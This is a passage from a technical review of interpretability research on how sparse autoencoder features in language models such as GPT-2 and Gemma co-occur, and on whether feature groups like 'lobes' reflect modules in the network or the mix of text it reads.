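In both models, the average group shrank as the SAE got wider, most clearly when the researchers left out isolated features. The share of features in any group also fell before levelling off. Among Gemma SAEs of the same width, groups were smaller when fewer features were active per token. Clarke and colleagues find these trends reassuring because they take them to mean that much of the co-occurrence comes from small SAEs with coarse features. According to the abstract of a related talk, *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, features co-occur more often than chance would predict even in large SAEs.

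The likely cause is feature splitting, in which narrower features replace a broad one, as Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe in *A is for Absorption*. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small SAE might have one feature for "red" and another for "circle", and would have to use both to represent a red circle. A larger SAE can have a single "red circle" feature instead, so the co-occurrence disappears even though the language model hasn't changed.

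The cap of 200 features is 26% of the smallest GPT-2 dictionary and 0.4% of the largest. It restricts the wide SAEs far more, so some of the fall in the share of grouped features may come from the method.

Training also pushes SAE features towards independence. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) shows where this enters. The usual sparsity penalty is a sum with one term per feature, and in Bayesian terms a sum of separate penalties corresponds to a product of separate probabilities:

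$$p(f) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{m} e^{-\lambda |f_i|}.$$

A product of this kind treats the features as independent, so the SAE starts from the assumption that knowing one feature is active tells you nothing about the others. Groups appear only where patterns in the text are strong enough to outweigh that assumption. The groups that do appear are therefore better evidence of real structure, while their scarcity is weaker evidence that most features are independent.

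If two underlying features nearly always appear together, an SAE may merge them into one, and counting how often SAE features co-occur would not reveal the merger. In experiments on synthetic data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found that its training algorithm reliably recovered the underlying features only when their co-occurrence stayed below a critical level. Independence among SAE features is therefore fairly weak evidence that the network's underlying features are independent.

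### Composition: "one of", "some of" and "all of"

Clarke and colleagues examined many of the groups by hand and found two common reasons for features to fire together. In *composition*, several features jointly express one meaning. In *ambiguity*, features for competing meanings are partly active at once.

They examined each group with principal component analysis. Each token on which the group fires has a short list of activations, one per feature. The analysis finds the directions in which these lists vary most and plots the tokens along them, so tokens that activate the group in similar ways appear close together.

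Their main example of composition is a group in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b that fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. The group has a hub feature with edges to several others. The hub fires most strongly on phrases like "one of our most popular packages", but it is active in all the cases they plotted, and the other features distinguish between those cases.

| Features active along with the hub | Typical phrase |
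|---|---|
| "one of *n*" | "one of five members" |
| "some of" | "some of the youngsters" |
| "all of" | "all of them" |
| "one of *n*" and "all of" | "each of", "both of" |
| "some of" and "all of" | "most of" |

The phrase's meaning also depends on which feature is more strongly active. It tends to mean a smaller quantity, such as "many of", when "some of" is stronger than "all of", and is closer to "almost all of" when "all of" is stronger. These mixtures are therefore predictable from the meanings of the two features alone. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports something similar in toy SAEs. An input that combined several underlying features activated roughly the same SAE features that each would have activated alone, with a few missing and hardly any unexpected additions.

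The hub is less reassuring, because anyone who labeled it from its strongest examples would call it a feature for "one of" and wouldn't expect it to fire on "all of them". A group in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small is a clearer example. Seven of its features each respond to a day of the week, and an eighth, when studied alone, looks like a second feature for Tuesday. GPT-2 treats "Monday" with and without a leading space as different tokens, and the researchers had to plot all eight features together to see that the eighth fires along with the others when the day has no space before it.

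It is unclear whether the composition belongs to the language model, because the same model activity can apparently look more or less compositional depending on the SAE. Clarke and colleagues found a similar quantity group with a sparser SAE for the same layer of Gemma, which averaged 22 active features per token instead of about 80, but its categories were more distinct and mixed less. They had also searched groups of five to seven features for cases that made sense, and they say Gemma's groups were generally less interpretable than GPT-2's, so the quantity group is a good example but probably not a typical one.

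Some groups appear to encode position. Five features in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small respond to different stretches of the random-looking string at the end of a shortened web address, and together they roughly indicate how far into the string a character is. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares such groups to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire in one region of space, so the combination of active cells indicates the animal's location. Clarke and colleagues have not yet measured how accurately the five features indicate position, and they suspect a larger SAE would use one feature for each position.

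### Ambiguity: the senses of "how"

Another group of five features in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small fires mostly on the word "how". Clarke and colleagues distinguish three uses of the word, which can express degree ("how difficult this issue is"), express manner ("how doctors can ethically use" something), or ask a question ("How did you guys meet?"). Clear examples of each use sit at the extremes of the plot and mainly activate one or two features. For examples between the extremes, such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, activation is spread across several features.

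They suggest that how activation is divided may represent the model's uncertainty about which meaning is right. If so, people could use it to see when an instruction is ambiguous to a model and which readings are candidates.

GPT-2 processes text from left to right, however, so it has to distinguish the three uses of "how" without the words that follow it. In the examples that Clarke and colleagues list, "how" usually follows "just" or "realize" when it expresses degree, usually follows a preposition such as "on" or "over" when it expresses manner, and usually starts a sentence when it asks a question. One of their examples of manner is "conclusions about how much wetland methane emissions", where "how" plainly concerns degree but follows a preposition. The features may therefore respond to the preceding words more than to the meaning. They could still reflect uncertainty, since the later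 words are not available to the model, but that uncertainty would differ from that of a person who has read the whole phrase.

Their Gemma example of ambiguity has a similar weakness. A group in layer 12 fires on possessive apostrophes and seems to separate objects, particular people and generic people (as in "the sellers' promise"). But every example listed for generic people, including the surnames Majors and Jones, has an apostrophe with no "s" after it. Spelling would explain these examples at least as well as meaning.

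Clarke and colleagues expect width to affect the two kinds of group differently. In wider autoencoders, groups due to composition should shrink as single features come to represent the combinations, but groups due to ambiguity could grow, because each additional sense of a word might get its own feature and a pun would still activate several of them at once. They did not test this, and the averages over all groups can't confirm or refute it.

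### Why the same layer gives both lobes and isolated features

Li and colleagues' lobes contain thousands of features each. Clarke and colleagues used an SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2b, with the same number of features, and found small groups among mostly isolated features. The SAE used for the lobes averages 41 active features per token, while the standard one that Clarke and colleagues describe averages about 80. Clarke and colleagues found larger groups when more features were active, so this difference should have made their groups larger rather than smaller.

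The difference in group size comes from the procedures. One caps groups at 200 features, so it cannot produce a lobe of 5,000, while the other uses spectral clustering, which cannot leave a feature ungrouped. These limits apply to any model, and would apply even if both teams had started from the same co-occurrence counts.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a less extreme procedure and gets an intermediate result. It scores pairs of features by normalised mutual information, based on whether each fired anywhere in a sample of text. It keeps the top 1% of pairs, which in a dictionary of 16,000 features would leave an average of about 160 edges per feature. It then runs Leiden, an algorithm that searches for densely connected communities, and discards those with fewer than four features, leaving 814 clusters. The procedure doesn't set the number of clusters in advance, although keeping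 a different percentage of pairs would presumably have changed it.

The unit of text has a separate effect, which can be shown with an invented example. Suppose 20,000 of 200,000 blocks contain code. One feature responds to loops and another to imports. Each fires in half of the code blocks, independently of the other, and never outside them. When a feature fires in a block, it fires on two of the 256 tokens, at random positions.

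The two features each fire in 10,000 blocks and share 5,000 of them, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 and a phi coefficient of 0.47. Each fires on 20,000 tokens, but they fire on the same token only about 78 times, so by token their Jaccard similarity is 0.002 and their phi is 0.0035. By either count, they co-occur ten times as often as independence predicts. The two features are connected only because both belong to code. This gives them a strong edge in a graph of blocks but a negligible one in a graph of tokens, where a strict cutoff would delete the edge.

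We should therefore expect graphs of long blocks to group features by the kind of document they appear in, and graphs of tokens to group features that describe the same word, which is what the two teams found. Neither team applied the other's grouping method to its own counts, so we don't know exactly how much each of the three choices contributed. Still, the cap and the forced partition are enough to explain the sizes of the groups, and the unit of text best explains their subject matter.

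### From sentences to chapters

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured how the same features co-occur in units of text of different sizes. They ran a biology textbook through a model with Gemma Scope SAEs of about 65,000 features and removed features that were not distinctively about biology, using textbooks on history and geology for comparison. They then recorded which of the remaining features fired in each sentence, and counted a feature as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it fired in any sentence there. At each of the four levels, they calculated Jaccard similarities and kept only each feature's strongest neighbours.

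To see whether the edges followed the subject matter, they assigned each feature to the chapter it was most associated with. The table shows the share of edge weight between features from the same chapter. It also shows the average graph distance between features from the same chapter, divided by the average between features from different chapters. A lower ratio means that chapters are better separated.

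| Unit of text | Edge weight within a chapter | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.870 | 0.828 |
| Paragraph | 0.811 | 0.781 |
| Subchapter | 0.575 | 0.849 |
| Chapter | 0.230 | 0.983 |

The share of edge weight that stays within a chapter falls from 87% at the sentence level to 23% at the chapter level, where features from the same chapter are hardly any closer together than other features. A feature counts as present in a whole chapter if it is active in just one sentence, so many features are probably present in most chapters and score highly with one another regardless of subject. The filtering favoured features concentrated in particular parts of the book, which probably makes all four graphs look more orderly than graphs of an unfiltered dictionary would. The filtering can't explain the decline, because every graph used the same features.

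A block of 256 tokens is about 200 words, so the blocks used to find the lobes are closest in length to paragraphs. In this textbook, paragraphs separated subjects about as well as sentences did, and slightly better on the distance ratio. Li and colleagues' choice of block therefore looks sensible for finding subjects, though whole documents might have worked much worse.

### Feature families

An earlier study of scientific abstracts shows that length is not the only property of a text unit that matters. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on embeddings of about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts, with each abstract represented as one vector. An abstract is often about as long as one of Li and colleagues' blocks, yet the typical group of co-occurring features had only five to seven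 members.

O'Neill and colleagues call these groups *feature families*. They kept only features whose activity a language model could predict well from a written label. For each pair of features $i$ and $j$, they calculated the share of abstracts activating $i$ in which $j$ also fires, and dropped shares below 0.1. They then built a maximum spanning tree, which connects features by the strongest remaining edges without forming loops. They pointed each edge from the more common feature to the rarer one, so that every family has a general parent with more specific children. To find narrower families, they removed the parents and repeated the process.

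Child features usually fire with their parent and rarely with one another. In the astrophysics SAEs, the typical co-occurrence between parent and child was 7 to 12 times that between two children. In the machine learning SAEs, it was 1.2 to 3.5 times. This pattern resembles the hubs and spokes in Clarke and colleagues' graphs. It also makes families a poor fit for lobes, because all the members of a lobe should tend to fire together.

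The families are small partly because of the tree and the threshold, but also because the SAEs allow only 16, 32 or 64 active features per abstract. This limit makes an abstract more like a single token in Gemma than like a block, which pools the active features of 256 tokens. The number of features that can be active in a unit probably affects group size more than the unit's word count does.

The median family size grew from six to seven in astrophysics and from five to seven in machine learning as SAE width tripled from 3,072 to 9,216. But O'Neill and colleagues also raised the number of active features from 16 to 64, and Clarke and colleagues found that more active features go with larger groups. The two changes may have offset each other, so these results don't contradict the trend in GPT-2 and Gemma. The share of features in families that the language model could describe well fell from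 36% to 24% in astrophysics but rose from 23% to 41% in machine learning, so it gives no clearer answer.

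## The view that modules must be found by how features affect one another

Most of the groups described so far come from counting which features fire on the same text. Other researchers look for computational modularity more directly, by measuring how features affect one another or the model's output.

Co-occurrence counts can group features that don't affect one another and miss features that serve the same function. Features for French and for cooking can both fire on a French recipe without affecting one another. A feature for singular subjects and one for plural subjects should rarely fire on the same token, yet later layers presumably use both to choose the form of the verb. Counting over longer blocks of text would not reveal this connection either, because almost every block contains both kinds of subject, so the two features would co-occur with nearly everything.

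The lobes also come from a single layer, and features in one layer cannot affect each other directly. Information in a transformer moves from earlier layers to later ones, so the effects of two features from layer 12 can only combine after that layer. Measuring their interaction therefore requires examining later layers.

### Choosing directions by their influence on the next layer

Bushnaq and colleagues built such a measure in May 2024, five months before the lobe preprint. Their *Local Interaction Basis* (LIB) replaces each layer's neurons with new directions, chosen in the hope that each will affect only a few directions in the next layer. They were testing an explanation of polysemantic neurons that doesn't involve superposition, so LIB never has more directions than the layer has dimensions.

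The method starts with a principal component analysis of each layer's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues discard the directions with almost no variance and rescale the others so that each has a variance of 1. This lets the method rank directions by what the next layer does with them rather than by how much they vary.

For the ranking, it works backwards from the final layer. For every input $x$ it computes the *Jacobian*, a table whose entry $J_{ij}(x)$ is the rate at which direction $i$ in the next layer changes when direction $j$ in this layer changes. It then pools the tables from all $N$ inputs:

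$$M_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i} J_{ij}(x)\,J_{ik}(x).$$

The eigenvectors of $M$ become the new directions. They are also the right singular vectors of the matrix formed by stacking all the Jacobians vertically. The eigenvalue of each direction is its average squared influence on the next layer. If an eigenvalue is close to zero, the activations vary along its direction with almost no effect on the next layer, so the method drops that direction. It scales the remaining directions in proportion to their influence.

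The small rotated network from earlier in this report shows how this works and where it can break down. Its two neurons carried mixtures of $a$ and $b$, and its outputs $p$ and $q$ copied $a$ and $b$. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are independent with a variance of 1, so the first step has nothing to correct, and that $p$ now carries $2a$ instead of $a$. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

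The eigenvectors of $M$ are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue 4, and $(-1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue 1. These are the directions of $a$ and $b$, so LIB recovers the two separate tracks. If $p$ carries plain $a$, as in the original example, both properties have the same influence. $M$ is then the identity matrix and every direction is an eigenvector, so LIB cannot single out the directions of $a$ and $b$. Exact ties are unlikely in a trained network, but in a near tie, noise would determine the choice of directions.

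Bushnaq and colleagues note that singular vectors give the sparsest possible interactions for a single input. For a whole dataset, they call their choice a guess at the best basis and have not proven that it always gives the sparsest interactions.

### Building a graph of influence

The next step is to measure how much each direction contributes to each direction in the following layer. Bushnaq and colleagues use *integrated gradients*:

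$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z=\alpha f(x)}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $f(x)$ lists the values of the earlier layer's directions on input $x$, and $F_i$ computes the value of direction $i$ in the later layer from such a list. The formula averages how sensitive direction $i$ is to direction $j$ as the whole earlier layer rises from zero to its actual values, then multiplies that average by the value of $j$. The contributions from every $j$ add up to the value of $i$.

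The strength of the edge between two directions, $E_{ij}$, is the root mean square of these contributions over all inputs. A plain average would let positive and negative contributions cancel. $E_{ij}$ is a downstream measure in Lange and colleagues' terms.

Ideally, Bushnaq and colleagues would define modules as parts of the graph that removing only a few nodes would disconnect. Finding these parts takes too much computation, so they approximate them by giving each edge the weight $\log(E_{ij}/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest edge that the network needs to keep its accuracy. An edge of strength $1{,}000\epsilon$ then counts only three times as much as an edge of strength $10\epsilon$, so several moderate connections can outweigh one very strong connection. The Leiden algorithm then searches for the division of the graph into groups that has the highest modularity score $Q$.

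### Modules in toy networks but not in language models

Bushnaq and colleagues first tried the method on a task where they knew roughly what the modules should be. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, which should interact little with one another. A good method should therefore find a separate module for each frequency.

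The method more or less found modules in one network out of five, where they mostly matched the network's three main frequencies (49, 38 and 36). But Bushnaq and colleagues had picked that network as their simplest example and had adjusted a Leiden setting that affects the size of the groups. The modules in the other four networks were less clear, and the researchers conclude that their clustering step does not work reliably.

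LIB did somewhat better at finding directions with few interactions. The comparison with principal components involved removing the weakest edges first and counting how many had to stay for the network to keep 99.9% accuracy. LIB needed fewer edges across the attention layer in all five networks, but in only three across the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that contains its neurons.

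The other toy network was a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of animal and vehicle photographs. Its accuracy was only about 47%. LIB needed fewer edges than principal components in every layer of all five copies, and 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. LIB also isolated one direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas principal component analysis had spread that distinction over several directions.

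To test what this direction did, Bushnaq and colleagues set its value on each image to the average for that image's true category, animal or vehicle. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This change should help only if the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles, so the improvement is good evidence that this is the direction's function.

The method mostly failed on language models. Bushnaq and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small and TinyStories-1M, a tiny model that writes simple stories. In GPT-2, the four most influential directions tracked a token's position in the text, but a random sample of the others had no clear meaning and were no easier to interpret than principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues could remove between 80% and 95% of the edges before the model's loss rose by 0.1, but they could remove nearly as many when they used principal components. The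 remaining edges across the attention and MLP layers were still too dense to interpret, and the graphs showed no evidence of modularity.

LIB had a more consistent advantage on TinyStories-1M, but Bushnaq and colleagues thought that a similar improvement on GPT-2, from removing about 80% of the edges to about 90%, would not have been enough to study its modules in detail.

They suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, contrary to their assumption. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The clustering step often missed the expected modules in the addition networks, so it could easily have missed real ones in GPT-2. I would treat its failure to find modules there as weak evidence that there are none.

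### Features that combine at a neuron

*Crosscoders* drop this assumption. They are dictionaries like SAEs, but each feature has a decoder direction in several layers, and there can be more features than dimensions. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to measure how far these features are from acting independently.

An MLP neuron adds up the contributions of all the active features and, in the simplest case, outputs zero unless the total passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and two features contribute 0.8 each. Neither has any effect on the output alone, but together they exceed the threshold by 0.6. Someone who studied each feature separately would conclude that neither affects this neuron's output.

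For every neuron and token, the measure identifies the *dominant* feature, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input. Every other active feature then counts as interacting with it. If feature $i$ is dominant at neuron $k$, the interaction of feature $j$ with it is proportional to

$$\lVert w_k \rVert \,\big|u_j\,(W_{\text{in}}\,d_j)_k\big|,$$

where $u_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, $(W_{\text{in}}\,d_j)_k$ is how strongly its decoder direction drives the neuron, and $w_k$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires. In ordinary crosscoders, the dominant feature accounted for an average of only 30% of the total size of the contributions at a neuron. Interaction is therefore the normal case, although it depends partly on the dictionary, since a training penalty raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction.

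The study applied this measure to a crosscoder with 1,536 features for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, another small story-writing model. It averaged the interaction for each pair of features and used the averages to sort the features into 73 clusters of about 21 features each. To test the clusters, the study gave GPT-4o descriptions of up to five features from one cluster and asked it to pick another member from five candidates. GPT-4o was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

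The clusters therefore contain features with related meanings. However, clusters made from co-occurrence might well pass the same test, and the test doesn't involve switching a cluster off to see what the model can no longer do. The measure still requires features to fire together, because a feature that is inactive on a token contributes nothing to any neuron there, so the features for singular and plural subjects would have almost no interaction. The averages leave out tokens where a pair does not interact, so a pair that interacts rarely but strongly can score highly, whereas most co-occurrence measures would give it a low score.

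### Attention heads that can pass information

Another approach leaves features aside and looks for modules among the model's own components. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores every pair of components in which one can write to the residual stream and a later one can read from it. Many of these components are *attention heads*, which move information from one token's position to another's. The score needs only the trained weights:

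$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert}.$$

The matrix $W$ describes what the first component writes, $R$ describes what the second reads, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $C$ is 0 if the second component reads nothing that the first writes. If their directions were random, $C^2$ would average 1 divided by the number of dimensions, or about 0.0013 in GPT-2 Small. Across seven models, Wang found that 70% to 89% of head pairs were far from the chance level. Some were well above it, and others were so far below it that their directions seem to be systematically kept apart.

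These scores divide the heads into communities. One contains all five *induction heads*, which let a model repeat the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Ablating this community removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier in the text. Ablating almost any group that contained all five heads would probably have a similar effect, so this result is little evidence of whether the rest of the community belongs with them. I find it more impressive that scores computed from the weights alone grouped the five together.

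A high score means that two heads could communicate, but it doesn't show that they do so on real text. Co-occurrence has roughly the reverse problem, since it shows what activates together on real text but not what is connected. Wang also describes work by Xu (2026) that groups heads by co-activation and checks the groups by ablation against matched random controls, so heads have now been grouped both by these scores and by co-activation.

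SAE features could be added to Wang's map, because an SAE's encoder reads from the residual stream and its decoder writes to it, but Wang leaves this for future work. The map would then estimate which features in one layer can influence which features in another, information that lobes do not provide.

### Components that control an answer

The most direct causal evidence about groups of SAE features comes from changing the groups and observing the model's answers. Deng, Hu and colleagues did this in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), using Gemma 2 2B, the model in which Li and colleagues found the lobes. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features at each layer and ran one short prompt at a time. A typical prompt gave the capitals of three countries and left the model to fill in the capital of a fourth.

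At each layer they kept only the features that were among the five most active on at least one token. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. They then removed features active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text, which tend to be too general to interpret. They treated each set of features still joined by a chain of links as a *component*.

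Although it links features between layers, this method still measures co-occurrence. Two features that each fire only on the same single token of a prompt have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they represent and whether or not one affects the other. In a prompt about capitals, the features for China presumably end up together because they all fire on the word "China". Features for the idea of a capital city would fire at the same point in each of the prompt's four sentences and form a different component. Deng and colleagues also run an experiment on each component after they find it.

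They set all the features in a component to zero and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. For most prompts, two or three components had a much larger effect than the rest. When asked for the capital of China, the model normally gives "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China component, its top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%), which are capitals, but of the wrong countries. Without the capital component, its top answers included "the", "China" and "Beijing", none with a probability above 12%.

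Deng and colleagues then tried to make the model answer a different question from the one in the prompt, for example by ablating the component for China and amplifying the one for Nigeria. They call an entity or word such as China a *concept*, and what the prompt asks about it, such as its capital, a *relation*. The three tasks covered facts about 10 countries, translations of 11 words into three languages, and five transformations of eight verbs, such as into the past tense. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the amplified components.

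| Task | Changing the concept | Changing the relation | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, the two changes hardly interfere. If they succeeded independently, both would work about 89% of the time (0.96 × 0.93), and the actual figure was 90%. For translation, the expected figure is about 74% and the actual figure was about 64%, so there is some interference. The verb results are too uneven for this comparison to mean much. Changing the relation never worked for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense, but it worked 81% of the time for the first letter. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle some of these broader relations.

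The success rates are probably somewhat inflated. Deng and colleagues chose the amplification strength that gave the highest success rate on the same tests, and small changes in strength could matter a lot. In the translation task, the success rate for changing the word fell from 75% to 51% when they doubled the strength, and to 18% when they tripled it. They also selected the components partly by hand, using different rules for different tasks. For country facts, they looked for components whose removal changed the answer in a sensible way. No single component did this in the other two tasks, so they combined several that seemed relevant.

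However, they extracted the components with one style of prompt and tested them with another, so the components cannot depend entirely on the original wording. The country results also held in the larger Gemma 2 9B, with success rates of 93%, 97% and 92%.

Changing only a component's most influential feature, instead of the whole component, gave 83%, 83% and 75% on the country task. Changing whole components worked clearly better, but one feature was enough for most of the effect. Part of the difference may be because amplifying many features is a larger intervention than amplifying one.

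The components for concepts and relations tended to occupy different layers. Eight of the 10 country components began in the first layer, as did all the components for words and verbs. Some continued through nearly the whole network. Most relation components were in the last quarter to half of the network. The prompts may explain some of this pattern, because the word "China" is available to the first layer, whereas the model needs several words of context to work out what the prompt is asking.

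Deng and colleagues also tested whether removing a component damaged unrelated abilities. Ablating the country components left accuracy at 100% on verbs and at or near 100% on other country questions, but lowered it to 93% on translation. Ablating the translation components did not affect the other two tasks, but lowered accuracy on other translations to 83%. Ablating the verb components lowered accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%. The country components therefore come closest to being separate modules, at least for the few abilities tested. The verb components seem to include features that the model uses for many other things.

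### Features whose effects depend on the context

Defining a feature's module by the feature's effect works better if that effect is stable. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this on layer 12 of the same Gemma model, using three kinds of SAE with about 65,000 features. They used four tasks in which the model has to use information from the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier or applying a made-up rule. For each task, they first selected the features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and in nearly all versions of the task. Any two features selected for the same task therefore fired together on at least 80% of its examples.

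They tested whether the selected features mattered by ablating them all at once, then doing the same with 20 random sets of equal size and similar activation frequency and strength. In one task the model had to learn arbitrary labels for groups of words. Ablating nine selected features reduced its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine random ones left it at 93.6% on average. The selected features did more damage than the random sets in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although in one case the drop was only 4.3 percentage points. The results show that a small set of features chosen for firing together on one task can be essential to it, though these sets are not lobes.

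Hoang and colleagues then ablated the features one at a time in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Only three of the 239 features selected for the four tasks shifted the scores in the same direction each time, as a feature with a stable effect would. The effects of 159 features fitted none of the categories in the analysis, and those of another 74 were spread across many directions.

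This makes sense for a feature that helps with copying, because the same function requires raising the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Features tied to facts about cities and countries had more consistent effects. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of those with enough data had effects confined to a few directions, but a single stable direction was still very rare.

Grouping features by their average effect on the output would therefore put many features that do the same job into different groups. Hoang and colleagues did not try to group features by their effects. Doing so would probably require comparing the effects of different features within the same contexts, or measuring their effects on later features instead of on the output.

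### What it would take to test a lobe

Deng and colleagues' components and Li and colleagues' lobes both start from co-occurrence but are otherwise very different. The plotted components have up to about a hundred features each, spread over many layers, while a lobe has thousands from a single layer. A component comes from one prompt or a few similar ones and leaves out most of the dictionary, including all the most common features. The lobes come from tens of thousands of documents and include every feature.

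The evidence for components also differs from the evidence for lobes. Changing a component changes the model's answer in a way we can predict from the component's contents. The evidence for lobes includes no such intervention, and we can infer little from the success of small components about what ablating a lobe would do.

Switching off the mathematics and code lobe would almost certainly make the model worse at code, but this would not show that the lobe is a module. Suppose the lobe supplies 20 of the 41 active features on a typical token of code and 10 of the 41 on a token of English. Removing it would delete about half of the SAE's description of the code and a quarter of its description of the English. Performance on code would fall more simply because the lobe contains the features that fire on code, which is how Li and colleagues identified it.

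A fairer test would use the same text throughout. On a passage of code, one could compare the damage from removing some of the code lobe's active features with the damage from removing the same number of features, with the same total activation, from the other lobes. If the code lobe processes code, removing its features should hurt the model's performance more.

Even this would only show that the lobe matters for code. To test whether it is a module in the computational sense, researchers would also have to construct lobes in a later layer and check whether changes to one lobe mostly affect the matching later lobe or spread evenly across all of them. The tools for this already exist, since Deng and colleagues used SAEs from layers throughout this model.

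## Whether lobes describe the network or the text it reads

Until someone intervenes on a lobe, the evidence for lobes is statistical, and it may simply reflect the very different kinds of document in the Pile. Because some of those documents contain code, features that respond to code will fire in the same blocks of text, whether or not any part of the network specialises in code. The dispute is about how much of the lobe result this explains.

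### How document types create co-occurrence

Suppose code makes up 10% of the blocks in a collection, and two features each fire in 30% of code blocks and 1% of other blocks. Within each kind of text, the features fire independently, and neither affects the other.

Each feature then fires in 3.9% of all blocks (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01). Both fire in about 0.91% of blocks (0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.01²), which is six times the 0.15% that chance would produce. Their phi coefficient is

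$$\phi = \frac{0.00909 - 0.039^2}{0.039 \times 0.961} \approx 0.20.$$

All of this 0.20 comes from mixing the two kinds of text, since phi is zero within the code blocks and within the other blocks. When two features are related only through a document type, their phi is the product of each feature's phi with that type, here about 0.45 × 0.45. Two features that both fire more often on code than on other text therefore have a positive phi, and so do two that both fire less often on code. A pair with one feature of each kind has a negative phi. Spectral clustering would divide such a dictionary into a code lobe and a lobe for everything else, even if the network had no modules.

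The result also depends on how much code the collection contains. If code made up 1% of the blocks, the same two features in the same network would have a phi of about 0.07.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found real cases of this in The Pile. Sun also co-wrote the lobe study, but this paper uses SAE features as labels for documents, to learn about the documents themselves. The SAE has about 65,000 features and reads layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model from Meta. Jiang and colleagues recorded which features fired anywhere in each of 5,000 documents, then looked for pairs that co-occurred strongly even though their descriptions had little in common.

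Features for questions and answers co-occurred with features for software, and biographical features co-occurred with features for lists of categories. The researchers read the documents and found that the first pattern came from discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and the second from Wikipedia articles with category lists attached. Stack Exchange and Wikipedia are both major sources for The Pile. The SAE learned its features from chat transcripts, so these patterns reflect the text being read more than the SAE's training text.

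Another experiment changed the text but kept the model and the SAE the same. It added 10 artificial texts to 990 from The Pile, with odd combinations such as Croatian with lots of emojis, or the rules of baseball in slang. Pairs of features matching these combinations then stood out among the co-occurring pairs. Ten documents were too few to change a lobe of 5,000 features, but they created strong co-occurrence between particular features without any change to the network.

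Jiang and colleagues also used spectral clustering to group documents by the features they share, while Li and colleagues used it to group features by the blocks of text they share. Both methods start from the same kind of table, with features along one side and pieces of text along the other. If grouping the documents describes the text, then the claim that grouping the features describes the network needs further argument.

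### SAEs as topic models

Statisticians have long used *topic models* to find themes in a collection of documents. The best known, *latent Dirichlet allocation*, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that an SAE does much the same thing with vectors.

They suppose that a document's embedding $D$, a single vector that represents the whole document, is a weighted sum of topic directions plus noise:

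$$D = s\,W\theta + \varepsilon.$$

The columns of $W$ are the topic directions, $\theta$ lists the share of each topic and adds up to 1, $s$ is the total strength, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Now write $a = s\theta$ for the amount of each topic. If $s$ follows an exponential distribution with rate $\beta$ and every mixture of topics is equally likely in advance, the most probable topics for a given embedding are those that minimise

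$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D - Wa\rVert_2^2 + \beta\lVert a\rVert_1.$$

The second term appears because the amounts are never negative, so their sum is $s$. This is the SAE loss with the usual penalty on the sum of the activations. The decoder directions correspond to topics, and the activations correspond to the amounts of each topic in the document.

Girrbach and Akata conclude that we should think of SAE features as themes that combine to explain an embedding, and expect them to be less useful for steering a model. Their derivation applies to one vector per document, but the SAE behind the lobes takes one vector per token and has features for things as local as a punctuation mark. The derivation also assumes topics vary independently, so it doesn't predict lobes. It is relevant here because it implies that an SAE trained with this loss can find themes in text even if the network has no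 corresponding parts.

### What the two significance tests rule out

Li and colleagues do have a further argument, which is that lobes match decoder directions. Both of their significance tests concern this match.

The test with shuffled labels rules out the hypothesis that the direction-based clusters and the lobes are independent, but it doesn't show why they are related. Both clusterings could follow document type, or both could follow how often features fire.

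The test with random directions rules out the hypothesis that a feature's position is unrelated to what it responds to. This was never very likely, since earlier researchers had already seen related features near one another on maps.

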